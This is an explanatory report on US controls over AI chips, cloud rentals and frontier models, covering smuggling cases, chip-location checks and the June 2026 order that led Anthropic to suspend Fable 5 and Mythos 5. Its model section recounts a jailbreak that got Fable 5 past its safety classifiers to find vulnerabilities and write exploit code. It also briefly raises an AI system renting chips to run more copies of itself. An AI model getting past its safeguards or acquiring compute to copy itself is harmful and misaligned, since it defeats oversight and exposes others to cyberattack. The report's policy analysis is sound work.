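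Before the chips leave the country, an independent laboratory must confirm their specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. It can test a representative sample from each batch. The testing guards against an exporter shipping a faster chip than it declared, but does not check who will use the chip.

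The conditions on users depend mainly on the ultimate consignee, the company that receives the chips. It must have KYC procedures that prevent military users, sanctioned parties and other prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, and the exporter must describe these procedures to BIS. If the consignee rents the chips out, the exporter must also list the intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The consignee cannot pass models trained on the chips to users not listed in the licence application unless BIS agrees.

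The vendor therefore has to answer for people it has never dealt with. A Chinese cloud company assesses its own customers and tells the American exporter who they are, and the exporter passes the list to BIS. The exporter can check the names against sanctions lists, but it has no independent way to learn whether the list is complete. The list covers only the users intended at the time of the application, and the chip cannot report a new user who logs in a year later. BIS promises to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by methods it considers appropriate, but it does not specify any.

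The treatment of subsidiaries is odd. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review if it wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but it faces a presumption of denial if the data centre is in Malaysia. This may be because the new policy requires exports to go directly from the United States, where the laboratory can test them, but that explanation does not appear in the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year, but a single licence can cover very large sales. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Nvidia had since stopped selling H200s under these licences, though it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips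 in China in its latest quarter.

### How chips reach buyers who could not get a licence

In 2025 Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence, such as court records, news reports and online advertisements, covers only the smuggling that somebody noticed.

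Prosecutions give firmer figures for individual schemes. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that a network had exported or tried to export. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. According to prosecutors, members of the network bought chips through straw purchasers, who posed as the real customers, and falsely labeled the goods.

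In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia, acting as the buyer on paper, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro itself was not a defendant.

The alleged scheme also shows how smugglers can defeat an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recount from the indictment that the conspirators replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers would have found nothing wrong. During the inspection, one of the defendants also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

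A front company is useful because it only has to lie to the exporter about who will use the chips. It can truthfully say that it has an address in a permitted country, appears on no sanctions list and can pay. This is the same binding problem that age checks have, since the exporter has verified one party and another receives the goods. Some fronts are shell companies with no other business. Others are real data centre operators or brokers, which are harder to detect because large orders are normal for them.

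In late November 2026, Nash reported that federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

### Inspecting and recalling chips after a sale

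Licence checks happen before the chips leave, but most diversion happens afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to verify a chip's location, user or purpose that BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate the main ones that a vendor or its auditors could use on chip sales as follows:

| Check | What it can establish | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
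| Tracing export documents | Whether the paperwork agrees from factory to data centre | Low | Forged papers and hidden ownership |
| Enhanced KYC | Whether the buyer has links to a restricted party | Medium | Incomplete company data; no use after the sale |
| Live video inspection | Whether the chips appear to be in the building | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are in the building and working | High | Cost, staff and convincing dummies |
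| Random return requests | Whether particular chips are close by | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Timed signals | How far a running chip can be from a trusted server | High | Chips that are in transit or switched off |

The ratings are the authors' judgement rather than test results, and "high" is supposed to mean difficult to evade even for a well-funded, state-linked group. On-site inspection deserves that rating only if inspectors switch the machines on, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend after the Super Micro case. Better still, inspectors could use each sampled chip's built-in key to verify its identity.

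Random returns would not require a visit. BIS would keep a register of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a place such as a nearby US embassy. A chip that had been moved to another country would be hard to return in time. The burden on honest owners would be modest, because data centres already replace faulty chips. The operators of one fleet of 1,056 GPUs replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

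A small sample can catch large-scale diversion. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips is missing and BIS requests *n* chips at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a request of 30 chips, that chance is 96% if 10% of the chips are missing, but 26% if 1% are missing. Random returns would therefore work much better against a front company that has shipped most of its stock to China than against an employee who steals a few chips.

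### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip that is running and connected to a network can be checked remotely. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign the number with its secret key and return the signature. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

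Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Here *d* is the distance from the server to the chip, *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. In ordinary optical fibre, *v* is about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds over fibre. Some links carry signals at close to the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would set the limit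 at 600 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

A slow reply reveals much less about where the chip is. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, in a circle that includes both Singapore and southern China. It may also be near the server but on a congested network. The time the chip takes to sign the number makes the circle larger still. Using several landmark servers can narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside all their circles, but the method works best when one of the servers is close to the chip.

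Verifying location by network delay is harder near borders. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to exclude the Chinese side. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Twenty miles corresponds to only a third of a millisecond on fibre, and ordinary network delays are often longer.

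Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to interfere with the measurement. An operator can lengthen the signal's path to hide where a chip is, or use unusually fast links to make it seem closer. Fast links work against a verifier that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not against one that uses the speed of light. An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its clock. If somebody manages to copy the key out of the chip, another device could answer in its place, and the verifier could no longer use the formula to locate the chip.

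Even a genuine, fast reply shows only that one chip was within a certain radius at one moment. It gives no information about chips in a warehouse or shipping container, where a smuggler may be holding them. It also doesn't show who owns the chip or who is using it. A GPU can stay where its licence requires and still serve a customer in Beijing, because customers can rent chips remotely.

Cost is a minor obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter averaged about $12.5 million every 15 minutes.

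### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia has built a version of this system. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines server data with signal delays to estimate whether chips are at their authorised sites, and it covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs.

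That is a small part of what Nvidia sells. If each GPU and the equipment around it brought in $50,000, Nvidia's data centre revenue for one quarter would correspond to about two million GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The neoclouds most likely to comply with a tracking rule are those that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia. A front company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear has little reason to keep the software running, though it could at least prompt an investigation if the software stopped reporting.

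Nvidia can put pressure on an uncooperative cloud company mainly by refusing to sell it more chips, which is a serious threat while demand exceeds supply. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that neoclouds must now disclose who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Such a list could show that one Chinese company planned to rent most of a new data centre in Malaysia, but as with the January rule, Nvidia would be relying on what the neocloud told it.

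### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on advanced AI chips after export. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable and using techniques feasible at the time of enactment.

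The bill allows the mechanism to be software, hardware or a physical measure, although people often describe it as a tracking mandate. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company statements as alternatives to timed signals. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. If it accepted only companies' own statements, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

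Supporters argue the existing controls depend on promises that nobody can check once a chip is abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Supporters also say the technology exists, and the low cost estimates and a rudimentary prototype on the H100 support that claim.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. About two weeks later, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement, which makes it hard to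 argue that the bill's requirements are infeasible for chips in cooperative data centres. The objection that they are untested is stronger, because no published trial shows how often timed signals would detect a determined smuggler or wrongly flag an honest operator with a slow connection.

Tracking could also put off foreign customers, who may suspect that it could be used to spy on them or switch off their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches. Customers have less reason to object to a system that only measures delays than to one that collects detailed data about their servers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects server data, so customers have some reason to ask what that data includes.

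Other critics think the bill asks for too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, which is longer than the one in the original bill.

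The bill's prospects improved sharply in the second half of 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other measures against China. Of these, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three, and that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December.

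As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but Congress had not passed it and congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If this one includes the committee's one-year deadline, vendors could ship chips without a security mechanism until late 2027. The requirement would not apply to chips already abroad unless somebody exported or transferred them again.

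## Cloud providers and the identity of those who rent computing power

A company in Beijing that cannot buy advanced AI chips may be able to rent them in Malaysia or Virginia and use them over the internet. The chip vendor has no dealings with that customer, but the cloud provider opens the account, sends the bill and can end the service within minutes.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider records who opened an account, how they pay, which chips they have, for how many hours, and which network addresses they log in from. How much it knows about the people behind the account depends mostly on how much they spend. An AI company that wants 10,000 chips for a year negotiates a contract and has its finances checked, while someone who wants one machine for an afternoon fills in a form. Cloud companies told the US Commerce Department in 2021 that they collected no uniform set of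 data from new customers, though they normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

A cloud provider normally does not see what customers do with the chips they rent. Customers run their own software, often encrypt their data, and expect the provider not to look. The provider also does not have a list of its customers' own users, such as a 15-year-old who uses a customer's companion app.

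*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, argues that cloud providers can largely tell, from information they already have, what type of large workload a customer is running and how much computing power it has used. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with use. A provider could therefore tell that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model is meant for drug discovery or missile design.

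### KYC for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train the most capable models. At the time, US providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips. Under the scheme, a provider would identify its large customers, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could also order it to refuse service to particular entities. The Commerce Department would need enough technical staff to run the scheme, and the US government would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

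Egan and Heim argue for acting at this layer because a rental is easier to control than a sale. An exporter has to judge the buyer in advance, because nobody can recall the chips afterwards. A cloud provider can let a Chinese customer use a few chips and cut it off if its usage climbs. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they expected to reduce American providers' market share and push China towards its own chips. The argument is most convincing for large American clouds. A small foreign data centre that depends on one Chinese customer can see the same usage figures but has a strong reason not to act on them.

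The scheme would miss companies that train models on their own chips, because they have no cloud provider. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies could monitor and record their own use. They also consider the possibility of an AI system renting chips for itself, perhaps to run more copies of itself. They recommend that providers make sure a legitimate legal entity is behind every account, which a working email address and a payment card would not establish.

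*Governing Through the Cloud* describes cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies, with four possible roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against violators. Providers can do much of the record keeping with billing data alone. Verification can require them to learn more about their customers' work, and customers would worry about their trade secrets. Enforcement is technically simple because the provider can suspend the account, but a mistaken suspension could stop a hospital's software as well as a training run.

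### Calculating operations from a bill

Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, partly because providers already bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. The conversion is:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

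Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H200 working with 16-bit numbers. It runs them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds:

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 10^4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

This is above 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

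The provider's bill shows 24 million chip-hours but not the utilisation. If the provider assumed 20%, it would estimate 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and if it assumed 100%, 8.6 × 10^25. The estimate also depends on the number format, because the same chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Even with such errors, the provider can find the few customers who deserve a closer look. One chip rented for four hours would perform about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

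### Splitting a training run between providers

If the customer divides the same run equally among five providers, each supplies 2,000 chips and counts about 7 × 10^24 operations. That is below 10^25, so none has anything to report, even though all five calculated correctly.

Splitting a run this way slows training. Normally, each group of chips uses part of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and the groups have to combine their results before the next step. Inside a data centre they do this over very fast connections, but links between data centres are slower. Suppose the model has 500 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter. Each group then has to send a terabyte at every step, which takes 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation itself takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle for eight-ninths of the time, and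 a run that would take 100 days in one data centre takes about 900.

Faster links would help, and so would exchanging results less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before combining their results. If the groups in the example combined results every 500 steps, the exchanges would add less than 2% to the running time, though the resulting model may be somewhat worse. The customer could also use the providers one after another and carry the partly trained model between them. Each provider would then have to supply all 10,000 chips for 20 days, an order large enough for its sales staff to remember.

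Shared records would let a regulator detect a split run of either kind. If every provider reported customers above 10^24 operations to a common register, the regulator could add up the five entries and get 3.5 × 10^25. The reporting threshold has to be well below the level of concern, or the parts of a split run would go unreported. Entries also have to identify customers consistently, because five shell companies would look like five medium-sized customers unless the register showed their common owner. Egan and Heim recommend that providers cooperate to limit evasion and that governments issue guidance on antitrust law, since competitors who exchange information about customers may otherwise break it.

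### The proposed rule of January 2024

BIS proposed a much wider identity check in January 2024 to carry out two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first, aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023.

An American IaaS provider would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign. It would have collected a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses, and verified the customer's identity through documents or other means, such as a database. The provider would also have needed a procedure for refusing or closing an account if verification failed. If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify its beneficial owners, defined to include anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control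 over it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security was particularly concerned about foreign resellers. It explained that hackers could rent American servers through resellers that might not record who their customers were, which left investigators with nobody to subpoena. American providers would therefore have had to make their foreign resellers verify customers too.

The proposal would also have required providers to notify the Commerce Department if they knew of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. They would have had to report the customer's identity and the training run. Foreign resellers would have sent similar reports through the American provider. Biden's order set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, which the 10,000 chips in the example above would take about 290 days to reach.

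The rule's two aims call for different checks. A hacker needs only one cheap server, so the identity check had to cover small customers, and a provider cannot tell which of them are foreign without asking everyone. Few customers do large training runs, so a provider can investigate each of them.

Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order behind the identity checks remained in force, so the government could still revive those checks. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill is weaker than the BIS proposal because a provider could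 choose not to report a customer it wanted to keep.

### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

US export law restricts sending goods, software and technology abroad. Whether logging in to a distant computer counts as receiving any of these is less obvious, and for years BIS said that it generally did not. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions:

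- In 2009 BIS concluded that a provider of computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create controlled technology and then downloads it.
- In 2011 it added that the provider does not need export licences for foreign IT staff who have access to customers' controlled data on its network.
- In 2014 it decided that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software if they cannot download it.

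These answers were sensible for the cases that companies had raised. Without the 2014 opinion, a firm offering accounting software online might have had to treat each foreign login as a possible export. But the same reasoning still applied when BIS began restricting advanced AI chips in 2022. A Chinese company needed a licence to receive an H100 in Shanghai but generally not to use one located elsewhere, and the provider had little legal reason to find out who owned its customer.

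### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

In 2024 Reuters examined public tenders in China and found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. One of them, Shenzhen University, had paid about $28,000 through an intermediary for an Amazon Web Services account with access to A100 and H100 chips.

Later rentals were far larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million, and that the Shanghai company INF Tech was due to use them. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter essay *AI*, relays a later Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. He argues that most of this resulted from a system the US government had chosen for good reasons.

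A customer's paperwork may reveal little about who will use the servers. In another case, described by the Journal in June 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers. Their employer had rented the servers through a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A check on the directors' nationality would have found no Chinese nationals, and the engineers' network addresses in Malaysia would have looked local.

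US officials have focused on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that officials suspect it of passing on the chips themselves. Smuggling chips into China was a crime, while renting them out from Malaysia was generally lawful. The cloud provider is best placed to know which happened, so a know-your-customer (KYC) duty is of little use if the provider is itself the suspect.

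### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority to control remote use. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced a companion bill, which was still in the Senate Banking Committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins.

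The Act had not become law by early December. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article published on 4 December by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it among legislation still on the way. Faisal's account of the annual defence bill names three measures against China that congressional leaders had agreed to include, and the Act is not among them.

The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The bill would not ban any rental by itself. BIS would still have to decide which items and users need a licence.

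That decision would largely determine the burden on providers. If BIS applied the rules only to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, a provider would have to investigate who owned its customers. If it applied them to every foreign person, the provider would need to know the citizenship and residence status of each engineer who logged in, including those who worked for American companies.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

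Without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule still regulates movements and changes of use of the chips, although some news summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe it as treating remote access as an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the position BIS took in its old opinions without entirely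 overturning it.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. TPP is the measure of chip performance used in the January 2026 chip rule. About 760 H200s or 330 Blackwell B200s would reach that threshold. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips performed like B200s, their combined TPP would be about seven times the threshold.

This threshold limits the speed of the chips, while Egan and Heim's threshold would limit the total number of operations. A customer with 750 H200s running at 40% utilisation would stay under the speed limit and still perform 10^25 operations in just over a year. The speed limit therefore seriously delays a company trying to keep up with the best models, but does not prevent it from doing that much computation.

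According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A company that rented 700 chips at each of five sites and linked them for one training run might therefore exceed it. But each site's operator would still have to find out about the other four rentals, and a customer who ran five separate chatbots would not need to link the sites.

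If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after the sale, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get one or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

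The rule relies on foreign cloud providers' need for American chips to make them investigate who owns their customers. It does not make them check individual users, so a Chinese citizen who works for a German company does not count towards the limit, but a German who works for a Chinese subsidiary does. The rule's summary refers to overseas data centres, so the rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover that case.

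### Costs, privacy and lost customers

Cloud companies and others objected to KYC duties from the start. In 2021, most commenters who discussed the burden told the Commerce Department that identity checks would be costly, and some doubted that they would work, since skilled hackers can avoid verification. The relative cost depends heavily on how much the customer spends. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 10,000-chip customer pays $48 million, and a $50,000 investigation of its owners would add about 0.1%. The same investigation would make no sense for a customer who spends $8 on an afternoon's work.

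The effect of checks on privacy also depends on the size of the customers they cover. Egan and Heim argue that monitoring usage requires no privacy trade-off, because providers already have the figures. That is fair for chip-hours, but identity documents and ownership records would be new data. Commenters on the first draft of the 2024 rule wanted any data collection to comply with European and Californian privacy law. A threshold like Egan and Heim's would exempt almost all individuals from checks, but a rule aimed at hackers could not use one.

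Commenters warned in 2021 that foreign customers might move to providers based outside the United States, an objection that has become easier to test. The November rule makes such a move harder because it covers American chips whatever the cloud company's nationality. The rule has also affected trade quickly. On 17 November, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. By early December, companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that is business the rule was meant to stop, and the total does not show how much of the rest came from lawful customers who could not get an answer in time.

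Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips may look for chips in China. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to shift training to China and run finished models overseas. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China. A cloud provider in Singapore can refuse a Chinese customer but cannot control those chips.

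## Model developers, account checks and the 2026 order to exclude foreign nationals

A cloud provider can see that a customer's chips are busy, but a developer that hosts its own model can read users' requests and refuse dangerous ones without knowing who sent them. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic would have to know each user's legal status.

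### What a developer controls when it hosts its own model

A hosted model's trained parameters stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, so every request passes through the developer's software. The developer can close an account, reserve a model or feature for certain customers, or refuse individual requests.

Anthropic's Fable 5 relies heavily on refusing individual requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each exchange and block the answer if they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who finds a wording that gets past them is more likely to get something harmless than something dangerous. As a result, the model also refuses to help honest programmers with some ordinary work.

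Usage records can reveal patterns that a single request doesn't. For example, a rival may send a model thousands of harmless questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy caused real problems with customers.

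The developer knows much less about the people behind the accounts, and the account details don't show their citizenship. A consumer account may come with an email address, a card number and a network address. A business account comes with a company name and some API keys, and the developer may never learn which employees use the keys.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

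Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

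Within hours Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, excluding foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from them. The argument doesn't extend to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

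The shutdown also cut off users the government had no apparent reason to fear. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while evaluating the two systems, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

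### Why Anthropic did not exclude only foreigners

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The shutdown showed that the company had complete control over access, but it lacked the necessary information about its users.

Anthropic could probably have sorted its own American workforce by immigration status within days, because US employers have to record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or otherwise authorised to work. Customers were much harder to sort. Anthropic described the order as covering foreign nationals, but Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person", which does not cover permanent residents. A passport check alone would therefore have excluded green-card holders who could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, and a driving licence would not have proved citizenship.

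Checking where a business customer is based does not show who uses its account. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, would have passed such a check, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and the licence requirement applied to them. Anthropic could have asked Legion to certify which of its staff were US persons and relied on it to keep the others out. Anthropic would have needed similar arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offered Fable 5 through their cloud platforms.

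All of this is possible, but it takes time, and Anthropic had only a Friday evening. Suppose five million people in the United States had applied to prove their status, and software had failed to settle 5% of the cases. At five minutes each, those 250,000 cases would have taken reviewers about 21,000 hours, or a month for 130 people. Anthropic would first have had to set up the software, hire the reviewers and decide which documents to accept.

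The order also made no allowance for error. Regulators generally expect age checks to be highly effective rather than perfect, so a service that misses a few teenagers can still comply. Under US export rules, a company can face civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if the mistake was honest. A nationality check that wrongly passed one foreign applicant in a thousand would be excellent by the standards of age assurance, but could still have left Anthropic with many violations.

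Most of the evidence that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It put more pressure on the government than a partial shutdown would have. Even so, Anthropic's explanation fits what a developer normally knows about its customers. The case is good evidence that a developer without nationality records cannot create them in an evening, but weak evidence about what the same company could do with six months' notice and a rule that specified acceptable documents.

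When BIS restricted the supply of computing power to Chinese companies in November, it gave data centres already serving them about three months to get a licence. Anthropic got no such period. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) criticises the lack of both a standard process for judging the security risks of AI models and proportionate remedies when the government finds a problem. The government could, for instance, have ordered Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 for a fortnight. That would have used a control Anthropic already had, without requiring users to prove their nationality.

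### How the government ended the restrictions

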